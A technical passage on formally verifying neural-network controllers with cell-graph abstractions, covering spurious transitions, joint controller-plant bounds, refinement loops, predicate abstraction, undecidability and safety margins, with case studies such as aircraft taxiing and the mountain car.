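Another improvement is to merge two successors that are far apart. No single state is likely to move to both, so the probability of entering either one is at most slightly more than the larger of the two edge bounds. Without merging, the bound is the sum of the two.

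The team tested horizons of 3, 6 and 9 steps on a robot with a laser scanner and a network of 32 neurons. For one cell, they compared the bounds with about 10,000 simulations. The bounds were always above the simulated probability, as they should be, but the gap grew with the horizon.

### When the bound over unlimited time is trivial

Over unlimited time, even an exact calculation may give an upper bound of 1 on the probability of reaching an unsafe node. Suppose every cell in the graph has a path to an unsafe node along edges with positive probability, and let K be the number of cells. From any cell, the worst-case choices then lead to an unsafe node within K steps with probability at least some fixed ε > 0. Under these choices, the probability of avoiding every unsafe node for jK steps is at most (1 − ε)ʲ, which tends to zero as j grows, so the bound is 1 for every starting cell.

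With Gaussian noise and a bounded safe region, a bound of 1 usually reflects the real system. If every step carries at least some fixed chance of a gust strong enough to push the robot into an obstacle, such a gust will eventually come. The true collision probability is then also 1, so smaller cells can't improve the bound.

The bound can be below 1 only if the graph has a closed set of safe cells, which the system can never leave once it enters. Such a set exists when a robot switches itself off at its destination, or when an aircraft encounter ends as τ reaches zero, which is why the VerticalCAS bounds are informative. But those bounds cover only a single encounter, whereas the 2019 proof also covered all the time after τ reached zero.

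If there is no such set, we can still bound the risk over a limited time. If the probability of failure in each step is at most p, the probability of failure within T steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is one in a million and each step takes one second, this bound is about 0.36 per cent for an hour of operation and 63 per cent for a million seconds, or about 12 days. The same formula applies to repeated encounters. If the bound for each encounter is 0.0605, the bound on the probability of at least one near mid-air collision exceeds one half at the twelfth encounter.

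## Spurious transitions and their causes

A single spurious transition out of an otherwise closed safe set of cells can make the result inconclusive. Spurious transitions appear when the bounds on the controller are loose, when we bound the controller and the plant separately, or when we draw a box around a set that isn't a box. Even if every transition is real, the graph is still imprecise because it rounds each set of next states out to whole cells and joins single steps into paths that no trajectory follows. Cai and colleagues call the error within one control period *one-step error* and the error from repeated rounding *multi-step error*.

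### Loose bounds on the controller

An earlier example used the plant x′ = 1.5x + u, the controller u = 1 − max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 1), and eight cells of width 1 between −4 and 4. With exact bounds on the controller, the backward search proved cells 3 to 6 safe.

Interval propagation gives a worse result. In cell 6 = [1, 2), the first neuron lies between 2 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, so the computed control input lies between −2 and 0, although the real controller outputs −1 everywhere in the cell. The computed next states run from −0.5 to 3 instead of from 0.5 to 2, which adds an edge from cell 6 to cell 7. Cell 7 leads to cell 8 and then off the grid, and cells 3, 4 and 5 all lead to cell 6. The search therefore marks all eight cells, and the edge from 6 to 7 is enough by itself to make the proof fail.

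If the controller chooses from a list of actions, the corresponding mistake is to include an action that the network never selects in the cell. In the mountain-car problem, the verifier Reluplex included three such actions. The network selects them just outside the cells, and Reluplex's numerical tolerance was too loose to exclude them. Julian and Kochenderfer removed them by reducing the tolerance. ReluVal made no such errors. It found 344,127 combinations of cell and action on 341,523 cells, so more than 99 per cent of the cells have only one possible action. Loose controller bounds therefore can't explain why the mountain-car proof covers only half the disturbance that the car withstood in simulation.

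### The lost link between state and control

Bounding the controller and the plant separately causes errors even if both bounds are exact. For the plant x′ = 1.5x + u with the controller u = −x, the real loop is x′ = 0.5x, so the true image of a cell [a, b] is [0.5a, 0.5b]. Separate bounds give [1.5a − b, 1.5b − a]. The difference is the same at both ends:

0.5a − (1.5a − b) = b − a and (1.5b − a) − 0.5b = b − a.

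Bounding the plant and the controller separately therefore adds one cell width to each end of the interval. For the cell from 2 to 4, the upper end comes from pairing x = 4 in the plant with u = −2, which the controller outputs only at x = 2.

With cells of width 4, these additions prevented a proof. If we bound the loop as a whole, the cell [0, 4] moves into [0, 2] and the cell [−4, 0) moves into [−2, 0). Each cell then has only a self-loop, which proves the system safe.

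More generally, let the plant be x′ = ax + u and the controller u = −kx, with a and k positive. The true image of a cell of width w has length |a − k|w, but bounding ax and u separately gives a length of (a + k)w. The excess is 2w times the smaller of a and k. It shrinks in proportion to the cells, so it still spans the same number of them. The excess is large when a strong controller counteracts an unstable plant, because the two terms nearly cancel and separate bounds don't capture the cancellation.

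### Boxes around slanted and curved sets

A box fits most sets of next states poorly. Suppose a plant with two state variables rotates every state 45 degrees around the origin in each period. A square cell becomes a square standing on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. If we rotated that box, drew a new upright box around the result, and continued this way for eight periods in total, the sides of the final box would be 16 times as long as those of the original cell, even though the true set of states would be back where it started.

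The mountain car's next position is p + v, which slants the cell into a parallelogram. If the cell is equally wide in position and velocity, the box around this parallelogram also has about twice its area. The inequalities for v′ − p′ described earlier remove most of the excess. Nonlinear terms such as sines and cosines also bend the edges of the image, so a shape with straight sides can only approximate it.

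### Rounding out to whole cells

The graph records only which cells the next states overlap, so touching the corner of a cell counts as reaching all of it. This magnifies small errors. If the computed range of positions for the taxiing aircraft extends one millimetre too far, it can add a whole column of cells 17 centimetres wide.

The taxiing cell worked out in the previous section shows how much each cause contributes. Its positions run from 2.06 to 2.23 metres and its headings from 2.81 to 3.28 degrees. If the network estimates both perfectly, then for such small angles one step of one second is approximately

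p′ = p + 0.087θ

θ′ = 0.56θ − 0.74p,

with p in metres and θ in degrees. This map reduces areas to 1 · 0.56 + 0.087 · 0.74 ≈ 0.62 of their original size. The table compares the true image with progressively looser sets.

| Set of next states | Area, in cells | Successor cells |
|---|---|---|
| True image | 0.62 | 4 |
| Smallest box around the true image | 1.0 | 4 |
| Box from separate bounds | 2.1 | 6 |
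| Box from separate bounds, steering between −3.5° and −2.5° | 3.9 | 8 |

Part of the increase in the last row may be real, because the network's estimates vary with the image. The first row contains no error. The region that the aircraft can actually reach is smaller than one cell but overlaps four, so all four edges are real. But the next step starts from all four cells, which cover about six times the area of that region.

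### Paths that no trajectory follows

A path in the graph can enter a cell at one point and leave it from another, because each edge only requires that some state in the cell moves to the next cell. That state need not be one that the previous edge leads to.

Cai and colleagues found an extreme case in a simulated emergency braking system. A car approaches a stopped vehicle, and a neural network reads camera images 20 times a second and sets the brakes. A grid of 100 × 100 cells divides distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, so each cell covers 0.6 metres and 0.3 metres per second. In the cell with the greatest distance and the lowest speed, the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres per period, but if it starts within 1.5 centimetres of the next cell, it can still cross into it. The same is true of each cell that follows, so these transitions form a path to the stopped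 vehicle.

This path covers nearly 60 metres in 99 periods, or about 5 seconds. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that time. With one period per edge, the analysis couldn't prove any of the 10,000 cells safe, even those where the car is far away and almost stationary.

### Why faster control is harder to verify

To measure how control frequency affects verification, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues analysed the taxiing system at four frequencies, and also with a controller that acts continuously:

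| Control frequency | State space proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

All five results use controller bounds estimated from samples, so a result is proved only if those estimates are correct. The forward search showed a similar pattern, with the reachable set shrinking to a small region around the centreline at 1 Hz but spreading out at higher fixed frequencies.

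ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues do not work out why the result falls all the way to zero, but we can derive this from the cell widths. On the grid that Cai and colleagues give for this system, a cell is 22/128 ≈ 0.172 metres wide in position and 60/128 ≈ 0.469 degrees wide in heading. Let δ be the control period in seconds. With the speed and wheelbase used earlier, the heading changes in one period by

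δ tan φ radians, or about 57.3 δ tan φ degrees.

At 100 Hz, δ is 0.01, so a turn of 0.469 degrees in one period would need a steering angle of about 39 degrees. On the runway, the steering formula gives at most 0.74 · 10 + 0.44 · 30 = 20.6 degrees if the estimates are accurate. Every heading cell therefore contains headings that stay in the cell for the whole period.

If the heading is positive, p increases very little in one period, but a state close enough to the upper boundary of its position cell still crosses into the next one. We can choose this state so that its heading stays in the same cell. The graph therefore has a transition from each position cell to the next with the heading cell unchanged, and these transitions form a path to the edge of the runway. Negative headings give the same kind of path to the other edge. Since zero lies on a boundary between heading cells, every cell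 on the runway has one of these two paths, so none can be proved safe.

From the centreline, such a path leaves the runway after 59 periods, or 0.59 seconds. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second can move at most 3 metres sideways in that time. Yet every edge on the path is real, so tighter bounds on the network or the plant can't remove the path.

The same calculation shows what happens at lower frequencies. Consider the heading cell from 0 to 0.469 degrees, where the aircraft drifts slowly outwards. At position p, a heading at the top of this cell stays in the cell for one period if

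δ(0.74p + 0.21) ≤ 0.469,

approximately. At 1 Hz, this is possible only up to 0.4 metres from the centreline. Beyond that, the controller turns every heading in the cell back towards the centre within one period. The limit is 1 metre at 2 Hz and 6 metres at 10 Hz, and it passes the runway edge at about 16 Hz. These distances assume perfect estimates and exact sets of next states, so paths in the computed graph may go further.

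The continuous controller avoids this problem because it has no control period. Each edge covers a time step chosen for the analysis, and this step can be long enough for the heading to leave its cell.

### Bounding the controller and the plant together

One way to restore the link between state and control is to add the plant's equations to the network as a final layer, so that a verifier bounds the next state directly.

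The best linear bounds for this purpose may be poor bounds on the controller itself. Take u = max(0, −x) − max(0, x) on a single cell from −4 to 4. The upper line for max(0, −x) is −0.5x + 2, and the lower line for max(0, x) is αx, where we may choose any α between 0 and 1. Hence

u ≤ −(0.5 + α)x + 2

x′ = 1.5x + u ≤ (1 − α)x + 2.

With α = 0, we get u ≤ 4, which is exact, but the upper bound on the next state is 6. With α = 1, the upper bound on u rises to 8, but the upper bound on the next state falls to 2, which is exact. By symmetry, the lower bound is −2, so this single cell is enough to prove the loop safe. α,β-CROWN adjusts such slopes automatically to improve the final bound, according to its developers' description in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues. If the plant is part of the network, the verifier tunes the slopes to tighten the bound on the next state.

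Cai and colleagues tried this on the taxiing system, but it failed. The verifier's first, rough bounds on the steering angle went beyond 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite, so the bounds on the next heading were infinite too.

The next method keeps the exact link between each state and its control input. For each pattern of on and off neurons that can occur in a cell, the network is linear, so the verifier nnenum can describe the states and their control inputs with a shared set of variables. It stores each piece as a *star set*, a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with linear constraints on the weights. A reachability method then replaces the plant's equations with a linear approximation and a bound on its error. For one taxiing cell, this reduced the number of successors from 18 to 13. When the analysis started from the whole initial set, the number of cells in which the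 aircraft finally settles fell from 661 to 383. The analysis took 51 hours of computing time in total, and the method requires a network of moderate size with only ReLU activations.

Combined networks have since become a standard test for verifiers. The 2026 competition included 12 networks from the cersyve benchmark, each containing a controller, its plant and a learned safety certificate. The verifier must prove that the certificate describes a forward-invariant set without unsafe states. The input set is the whole bounded state space, which has two to six variables. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six, with a time limit of about a minute and a half per case. SuperSimple, which uses linear bounds without splitting, also refuted six but proved none.

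A second benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor. It replaces the plant's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, which makes the problem easier for verifiers to accept. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 properties and refuted the other 12, while no other tool proved any. These proofs apply to the learned plant, and extending them to the original equations would also require a bound on the difference between the two. Neither benchmark uses a cell graph, but a query for one cell has the same form as the benchmarks' queries, with the cell as the input set.

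### Unrolling several control periods

Even when the bounds for one period are exact, rounding to whole cells and joining steps still introduces error. To reduce it, Cai and colleagues unroll the loop. They connect several copies of the combined controller and plant, feeding each copy's output into the next, and round to whole cells only after the last copy. Each copy needs its own latent variables because the image can change in every period, so two periods of the taxiing system give a network with six inputs instead of four.

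An edge that covers several periods could skip over an unsafe state, so the analysis must also compute the states after each intermediate period and check them for safety. It needs only the final states to continue the search.

From one cell in the taxiing example, the original method reached 55 cells after two seconds. Exact bounds for each period reduced this to 40, and unrolling two periods reduced it to 25. The final region shrank from 383 cells to 240. With cells twice as wide in both variables, only the two-period method could show that the aircraft stays on the runway. Unrolling two periods took 3,955 hours of computing time, 77 times as much as for one period.

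The braking system's networks were too large for exact analysis, but its plant is linear, so adding it as a network layer worked. Cai and colleagues used simulations to guess the range of cells that the next states overlap. They then asked α,β-CROWN to prove that no state leaves this range, and widened it until the proof succeeded. They repeated the analysis with slower controllers, and the results depend almost entirely on how much time each edge covers:

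| Time per edge | Control frequency and periods per edge | Cells proved safe, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 Hz, 1 period | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 Hz, 2 periods | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 Hz, 1 period | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 Hz, 3 periods | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 Hz, 2 periods | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 Hz, 1 period | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 Hz, 3 periods | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 Hz, 2 periods | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 Hz, 3 periods | 6,035 |

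The frequencies here follow the paper's main text, since its appendix appears to swap the labels for 5 and 20 Hz.

Slower control made the car slightly less safe in simulations, where the number of cells with a collision rose from 3,463 at 20 Hz to 3,617 at 5 Hz. But the number of undecided cells, taking the best result at each frequency, fell from 3,868 to 348. The type of network made little difference. At 10 Hz, a controller with transformer layers gave 390, 2,890 and 5,707 safe cells for one, two and three periods, almost the same as the convolutional controller in the table.

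For the convolutional controller at 10 Hz, going from one period to three raised the computing time from 125 to 374 hours. This is a much smaller increase than for the taxiing system, probably because bound propagation does not have to follow every pattern of neurons separately. Still, Cai and colleagues found more than three periods impractical.

The competition's old specification language could not express several uses of the same network, so users who wanted to unroll a loop had to build the copies into one large network themselves. The 2026 version removes this restriction, which makes unrolled problems easier to state, but the verifier still has to analyse every copy.

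### Local linear models

The local linear models that ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used for continuous control also keep most of the link between state and control, without an exact analysis of the network. Each model has the form

u = Ax + b + e,

where A and b come from fitting a linear function to the network's outputs, and the error e lies in a known range. Substituting this into the plant's equation lets the terms in x cancel as they do in the real loop. Only e remains independent of the state.

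For the weaker controller from the eight-cell example, take the cell from 0 to 2. The network outputs −x up to x = 1 and −1 after that. The model u = −0.5x − 0.25 + e, with e between −0.25 and 0.25, contains all these outputs. The next state is then

x′ = 1.5x + u = x − 0.25 + e,

which lies between −0.5 and 2. The true range is from 0 to 2, while separate bounds give −1 to 3. With cells of width 2, the linear models prove the loop safe from −2 up to but not including 2. Separate bounds need cells of width 1 for the same result.

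For about 80 per cent of the taxiing cells, verifiers could not determine whether the range of e was wide enough. Most of the remaining checks succeeded, but a few produced counterexamples that exceeded the allowed error by about 5 per cent. The team therefore widened the error ranges by 10 per cent and repeated the analysis. The share of the state space proved safe fell only from 84 to 83 per cent, but most of the checks were still inconclusive.

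Verifiers have since done much better on a selection of these checks. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), three tools settled all 60 queries, proving 59 and refuting one. In 2026, nine tools gave the same result, with an average limit of 15 minutes per query instead of the original experiment's 12 hours. One of them, SobolBox, bases its positive answers on sampling, so only the other eight count as verifiers here.

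Tools can therefore handle this kind of query, but the 2026 report does not explain how the benchmark's creators chose the 60. The taxiing grid has 16,384 cells. To turn the 84 per cent into a proof, we would need to settle the check for every cell, widen the error range wherever a check fails, and recompute those cells' edges.

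## Refining the cells, and when refinement cannot succeed

Smaller cells give tighter bounds, but halving the width of every cell in each of n dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ. Refinement therefore starts with a coarse grid and splits only some of the cells. A common way to choose them is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a technique from hardware and software verification that uses the abstract counterexample from each failed proof to decide where to split next.

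### The refinement loop

Suppose the search has found an abstract counterexample c₀, c₁, …, c_k. As before, F(S) is the set of all possible next states of the states in S. We then proceed as follows:

1. Follow the path with real states. Let S₀ be the initial states in c₀, and let Sᵢ₊₁ be the part of F(Sᵢ) that lies in cᵢ₊₁.
2. If S_k contains an unsafe state, a real trajectory follows the path, and the system is unsafe. Stop.
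3. Otherwise, find the first step from cᵢ to cᵢ₊₁ at which no states are left, so that Sᵢ₊₁ is empty.
4. Split cᵢ so that the states in Sᵢ are on one side and the states that can move to cᵢ₊₁ are on the other.
5. Recompute the edges into and out of the new cells, and search the graph again.

If S_k is not empty but contains no unsafe state, the path fails only because c_k contains both safe and unsafe states, so we split c_k instead.

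Step 5 takes little computation because only the new cells need new bounds on the network and the plant. Their successors are among the old successors of cᵢ, since part of a cell can reach only what the whole cell can reach. For the incoming edges, we check which new cells overlap the next states we already computed for each predecessor of cᵢ.

We usually can't compute F(Sᵢ) exactly, so we over-approximate Sᵢ₊₁. If an over-approximation is empty, the path is spurious. If none of the over-approximations is empty and no simulated trajectory enters the unsafe set, we don't know whether the path is real, and we can only split a cell and try again.

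As an example, take the plant x′ = 1.5x + u with the weaker controller from before, whose output stays between −1 and 1. The real loop is x′ = 0.5x between −1 and 1, x′ = 1.5x − 1 above 1, and x′ = 1.5x + 1 below −1. The safe set runs from −4 to 4 and the initial set from −1.5 to 1.5. We start with the three cells [−4, −1), [−1, 1) and [1, 4], and bound the loop as a whole, so that all edges are real. On the right-hand side, the refinement takes two rounds:

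| Abstract counterexample | Reached states in the first cell | States that can make the move | Split at |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 4] → outside | 1 to 1.5 | above 3.33 | 2.4 |
| [1, 2.4) → [2.4, 4] → outside | 1 to 1.5 | 2.27 to 2.4 | 1.9 |

States in the cell [1, 1.9) now move into the interval from 0.5 to 1.85, which overlaps only that cell and the middle cell. Two more rounds of refinement do the same on the left, and the proof succeeds with seven cells.

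### Choosing which cells to split

Uniform halving needs no counterexamples. In this example, it splits three cells into six and then twelve, and the proof succeeds with twelve. It also splits regions that don't matter, such as the middle cell, but it is simple and reliably makes every cell smaller.

Another rule is to split every cell that has a self-loop. This helps to prove that a system leaves a region, but not that it is safe. In the example, the splitting would never finish, because the states −2, 0 and 2 do not move. Any cell that contains one of them has a real self-loop, however small the cell is.

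Splitting along counterexamples can also go on forever. Take the stronger controller u = −x, bound it separately from the plant, and start with the cells [−4, 0) and [0, 4] and an initial set from 0 to 1. The search finds a path from [0, 4] to the outside node. No real state in the cell can make this move, so there is no natural place to split, and we halve the cell. The next counterexample goes from [0, 2) to [−4, 0) and then outside. Its first step is impossible because the real loop takes [0, 2) into [0, 1). We halve [0, 2), but the computed next states of [0, 1) run from −1 to 1.5, so the same path appears again. For any w > 0, the computed next states of [0, w) start at −w, so they overlap the cell to the left of zero.

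Either splitting [−4, 0) at −2 or bounding the controller and plant together completes the proof immediately. The joint bound removes the false edge across zero. If no state in a cell can make the transition an edge represents, it is therefore better to tighten the bounds before splitting the cell. If the same path keeps reappearing, the rule should eventually split the other cells on that path too.

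### The mountain-car study

In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer used self-loop splitting to try to prove that the mountain car reaches the top of the hill from every position between −1.2 and 0.6 and every velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. They computed a good policy on a grid of 100 positions and 100 velocities, then trained a network with five hidden layers of 30 neurons to imitate it. The network chose the same action as the policy 97.8 per cent of the time.

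The proof starts with every cell in the reachable set and checks whether the set shrinks until only the goal is left. A cell with a self-loop would stay in the set forever, so they split such cells until the self-loops disappeared. The result was 341,523 cells of very uneven size. The smallest were in three places:

- At low speed, the car's position hardly changes in one step, so the car can easily stay in the same cell.
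- Near position −0.45, at the bottom of the valley, gravity has little effect on the car's speed.
- Near position 0.4, the engine is only just strong enough to overcome gravity, and the car climbs slowly. With larger cells, the graph would include paths on which the car gets stuck on the slope.

They then compared three ways to find the actions that the network can choose in each cell:

| Method | Combinations of cell and action | Time on one processor |
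|---|---|---|
| 100 random points per cell | 344,126 | 173 s |
| ReluVal | 344,127 | 73 s |
| Reluplex | 344,130 | 57,360 s |

Sampling was slower than ReluVal and missed one action. Reluplex took about 16 hours, and its total includes the three false actions described earlier.

The proof covers disturbances of up to 0.25, half the limit of 0.5 found in simulations where the disturbance always opposed the engine. Random disturbances had no visible effect at any strength because they average out over time, so testing with them alone would have missed the failures at 0.5.

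Self-loop splitting worked here only because the controller never holds the car still. For example, at zero velocity and a position of about 0.31, full power to the right exactly balances gravity, since 0.0025 · cos(3 · 0.31) ≈ 0.0015. If the network output that action in that state, the car would stay there forever, and splitting could never remove the self-loop from the cell containing that state.

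### Cells defined by logical conditions

*Predicate abstraction* allows cells that aren't boxes. We choose a list of conditions on the state, called predicates, and put two states in the same cell if they satisfy exactly the same predicates. With m predicates there are at most 2ᵐ cells, many of which may be empty. A grid is a special case in which every predicate compares one variable with a constant, such as x ≥ 2. But a predicate can also relate several variables, such as "the gap is at least 5 metres" for two cars on a road. A grid of boxes over the two positions can only approximate this condition with a staircase of cells.

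We draw an edge from one cell to another if a solver finds a state in the first that can move to the second. Suppose x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 5, the only predicate is x ≥ y, and an action reduces x by 1. There is an edge from the cell where the predicate is true to the cell where it is false, because the solver finds the state x = y = 1, which moves to x = 0, y = 1. If a neural network chooses the actions, the solver must also check that the network chooses this action in that state.

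Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, introduced this method for networks that choose actions in planning problems. The state variables are bounded integers, so the number of states is finite but often far too large to list. In their first study, they used Racetrack, a problem where a car must drive around a map without hitting a wall, and measured only how computing time grew.

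In 2022, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann published a larger study with the same title, adding problems about stacking blocks, solving a sliding-tile puzzle and carrying packages across a bridge with a weight limit. Actions could fail in the first two. The team chose the predicates by hand, and each compared a single variable with a constant. With few predicates, each cell covered a large region, and questions about the network took a long time to answer. Adding many more made the questions easy but produced too many cells. The method was usually fastest with an intermediate number of predicates.

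In the block-stacking problems, the proof succeeded for all starting states once the predicates distinguished everything except move costs. In the sliding-tile puzzle, the proof covered 4,839 of 4,900 starting cells. In Racetrack, it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state, which left no abstraction. Listing all reachable states took less than a second for each Racetrack network but ran out of memory on every other problem.

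### Refinement for neural policies

The 2022 method needed someone to supply the predicates. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated this step in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023) by using the refinement loop, starting with no predicates.

An abstract counterexample can fail because the actions on its path cannot lead from a starting state to an unsafe state, or because they can but the network chooses a different action at some point. The refinement loop checks the actions first, because this does not involve the network. If the actions can lead to an unsafe state, the solver returns a concrete sequence of states, and the loop runs the network on each one to check whether it chooses the action on the path.

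Suppose the network does not choose the required action in the state x = 2, y = 5, but the edge is in the graph because the network chooses that action in another state of the same cell, x = 4, y = 5. The loop then adds the predicate x < 4, which puts these two states in different cells. It also adds the equivalent predicate for each earlier step, back to the start of the path. For example, if the previous action increased x by 1, then x < 4 after that action is equivalent to x < 3 before it, so the loop adds x < 3 as well.

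Checking a single sequence can miss a real counterexample, because the network might follow a different sequence with the same actions. If the number of states is finite, the refinement loop still reaches the correct answer eventually, because every round separates at least two states that shared a cell, and this can happen only finitely many times. This argument fails with continuous state variables, because we can split a cell forever, as in the example above.

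Vinzent and colleagues tested 27 networks, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Within 12 hours per network, the loop proved 14 safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. The safety proofs took between 9 seconds and almost 12 hours. The general-purpose verification tool nuXmv also found all 6 unsafe networks, sometimes much faster, but proved none safe.

The search order made a large difference. The loop first explores cells that satisfy most of the predicates true in every unsafe state and violate most of those true in none. Without this ordering, it solved seven fewer cases. Reusing edges from earlier rounds usually saved only a little time. Vinzent and colleagues put the method's practical limit at around 80 predicates, although three runs finished with more.

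The new predicates in this loop mention every variable in which the two states differ, even if the network ignores some of them. In a follow-up, *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a neural network verifier to find which of these variables affect the network's choice. They start from the state in which the network chooses the required action and move some variables towards their values in the other state. If the verifier proves that the network's choice cannot change, the loop adds no predicates for those variables. This sometimes made the loop faster, but no version was consistently best.

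*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to actions with random outcomes. The aim is to prove that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most some limit. One path is often not enough to refute this, so a counterexample is a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. Such a set can be spurious in a new way, because its paths may begin in different states of the same cell. For example, suppose the limit is 10 per cent and two such paths each have a probability of 8 per cent. No single starting state has a risk of 16 per cent, so the refinement loop must separate the two states. The method found useful bounds on problems where general-purpose probabilistic tools solved almost nothing.

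The refinement loop can also guide training, as in *Trainify*, a framework by Jin, Tian and colleagues that trains the controller on the cells themselves.

### How the cell width limits the result

Even in simple cases, refinement may only approach the true answer. The earlier loop x′ = 1.5x + u with u = −x halves the state in every period, so every interval from −r to r is forward-invariant, however small r is. With separate bounds, a grid of width w may be able to prove only some of these intervals closed.

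Let r be a multiple of w, and let the cell boundaries include zero. The computed next states of a cell [a, b] to the right of zero reach up to 1.5b − a. This is largest for the outermost cell, [r − w, r], where it equals

1.5r − (r − w) = 0.5r + w.

The interval is closed only if this is at most r, which means

r ≥ 2w.

With cells of width 2, the smallest interval we can prove closed runs from −4 to 4, and with cells of width 1, it runs from −2 to 2. To prove that the system can stay within 0.01 of zero, we need cells of width 0.005, or 1,600 cells between −4 and 4. Halving the cell width halves the interval, but we cannot prove with any grid that a system starting at exactly zero stays there. Bounding the loop as a whole relaxes the condition to r ≥ w, which has the same limitation.

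This rarely matters in practice, because safety does not usually depend on the system staying at a single point. But it raises the question of whether refinement eventually succeeds for every safe system.

### Why no procedure settles every case

Refinement does not always succeed. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994), in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems*, showed that a piecewise-linear function of two variables, applied repeatedly to its own output, can carry out any computation. A piecewise-linear function equals a linear function plus a constant on each of several regions, as a ReLU network does.

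A standard encoding shows how two numbers can run a program. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer with a finite list of instructions and an unlimited tape of zeros and ones. A head reads and writes one symbol at a time and then moves one place to the left or right. We store the tape to the left of the head in one number and the rest in the other. Starting with the symbol nearest the head, we encode the symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … as

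x = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/4² + (2b₃ + 1)/4³ + …

For example, 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 ≈ 0.859. The first symbol is 1 if x is at least 3/4, and 0 if x is between 1/4 and 1/2. We remove it by computing 4x − (2b₁ + 1), and add a new symbol b in front by computing (x + 2b + 1)/4. Both operations are linear plus a constant. We record the current instruction by adding an even number to one of the two variables, so each instruction has its own region of the plane.

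Gaps separate the regions, so we can join the pieces into one continuous piecewise-linear function, which a ReLU network can compute exactly. With the plant x′ = u, the network's output becomes the next state, and the feedback loop runs the program. If the unsafe set is the region for the instruction "halt", the loop is safe exactly when the program never halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

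Any refinement method that never gives a wrong answer must therefore fail on some safe loops. Suppose such a method could eventually prove every safe loop safe. We could run it alongside a simulation of the program. If the program halts, the simulation will eventually reach that point, and if it never halts, the method will eventually prove the loop safe. We could then decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

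With a single state variable, Koiran and colleagues needed functions more complicated than piecewise-linear ones for this construction. *Reachability problems in low-dimensional iterative maps*, by Kurganskyy, Potapov and Sancho Caparrini, shows that the question is also undecidable with one variable if the pieces can be ratios of polynomials.

### Safety with a margin

Refinement eventually succeeds if the system is safe with some margin for error. An *ε-chain* is a sequence of states that starts in the initial set and follows the loop, except that in every period the next state may shift by a distance of up to ε, in addition to the disturbances already in the model. The system is safe with margin ε if no ε-chain enters the unsafe set or leaves the grid.

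In the example with the weaker controller, x′ = 1.5x − 1 above 1, so a system that starts at 2 stays at 2. A shift of ε moves this fixed point inwards to 2 − 2ε, since 1.5(2 − 2ε) − 1 + ε = 2 − 2ε, and a system that starts beyond it eventually leaves the safe set. If the initial set runs from −r to r, with r between 1 and 2, the system is therefore safe with margin (2 − r)/2. The margin is 0.25 for r = 1.5 and 0.005 for r = 1.99. For r = 2, the system is still safe but has no margin. A single shift of 0.001 at x = 2 would make it leave the safe set 19 periods later.

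The following conditions are enough for refinement to succeed:

- The system is safe with some margin ε > 0.
- The loop has a Lipschitz constant L, so that states a distance r apart are at most Lr apart after one period with the same disturbance.
- The computed next states of a cell extend at most a distance η beyond the true ones, and η goes to zero as the cells shrink.
- The refinement eventually makes every cell as small as we like.

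Let w be the largest distance between two states in the same cell. We will show that the proof succeeds as soon as

(L + 1)w + η ≤ ε.

If the safety proof fails, the graph has a path c₀, c₁, …, c_k from an initial node to an unsafe one. We choose an initial state x₀ in c₀, an unsafe state x_k in c_k, and any state xᵢ in each cell in between. If the path ends at the outside node, we take x_k to be one of the computed next states beyond the grid.

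Because there is an edge from cᵢ to cᵢ₊₁, some computed next state z of cᵢ lies in cᵢ₊₁, and z is within η of the true next state of some state y in cᵢ. Since xᵢ and y are in the same cell, their true next states are at most Lw apart. Since z and xᵢ₊₁ are in the same cell, they are at most w apart. The true next state of xᵢ is therefore within Lw + η + w of xᵢ₊₁. This bound is at most ε, so x₀, x₁, …, x_k is an ε-chain that ends in an unsafe state or outside the grid. That contradicts the assumption that the system is safe with margin ε, so the graph has no such path.

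In the example with r = 1.5, L = 1.5, η = 0 and ε = 0.25, so cells of width 0.1 are guaranteed to work. The formula usually gives far more cells than necessary. Here it gives 80, whereas the refinement loop above needed only seven.

A network that chooses from a list of actions does not meet the second condition, because two nearby states can lead to different actions and therefore very different next states. The argument still works if we also allow a small error in the controller's measurement. The graph includes every action the network can choose anywhere in the cell, as if the measurement could be off by up to w. Refinement then eventually succeeds if the system stays safe under small shifts and small measurement errors combined.

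### Systems without a margin

As the cells shrink, the graph's reachable set shrinks towards the *chain-reachable set*, which contains the states that ε-chains can reach for every ε > 0. Pieter Collins and, separately, William Kalies, Konstantin Mischaikow and Robert VanderVorst developed the theory of such limits in the 2000s. For the loop that halves its state, the chain-reachable set from zero contains only zero, and the graph's reachable set, from −2w to 2w, shrinks to it. For the weaker controller with an initial set from −2 to 2, the real system never leaves that interval, but arbitrarily small shifts can carry it out of the safe set, so the graph's reachable set never becomes small enough to prove safety.

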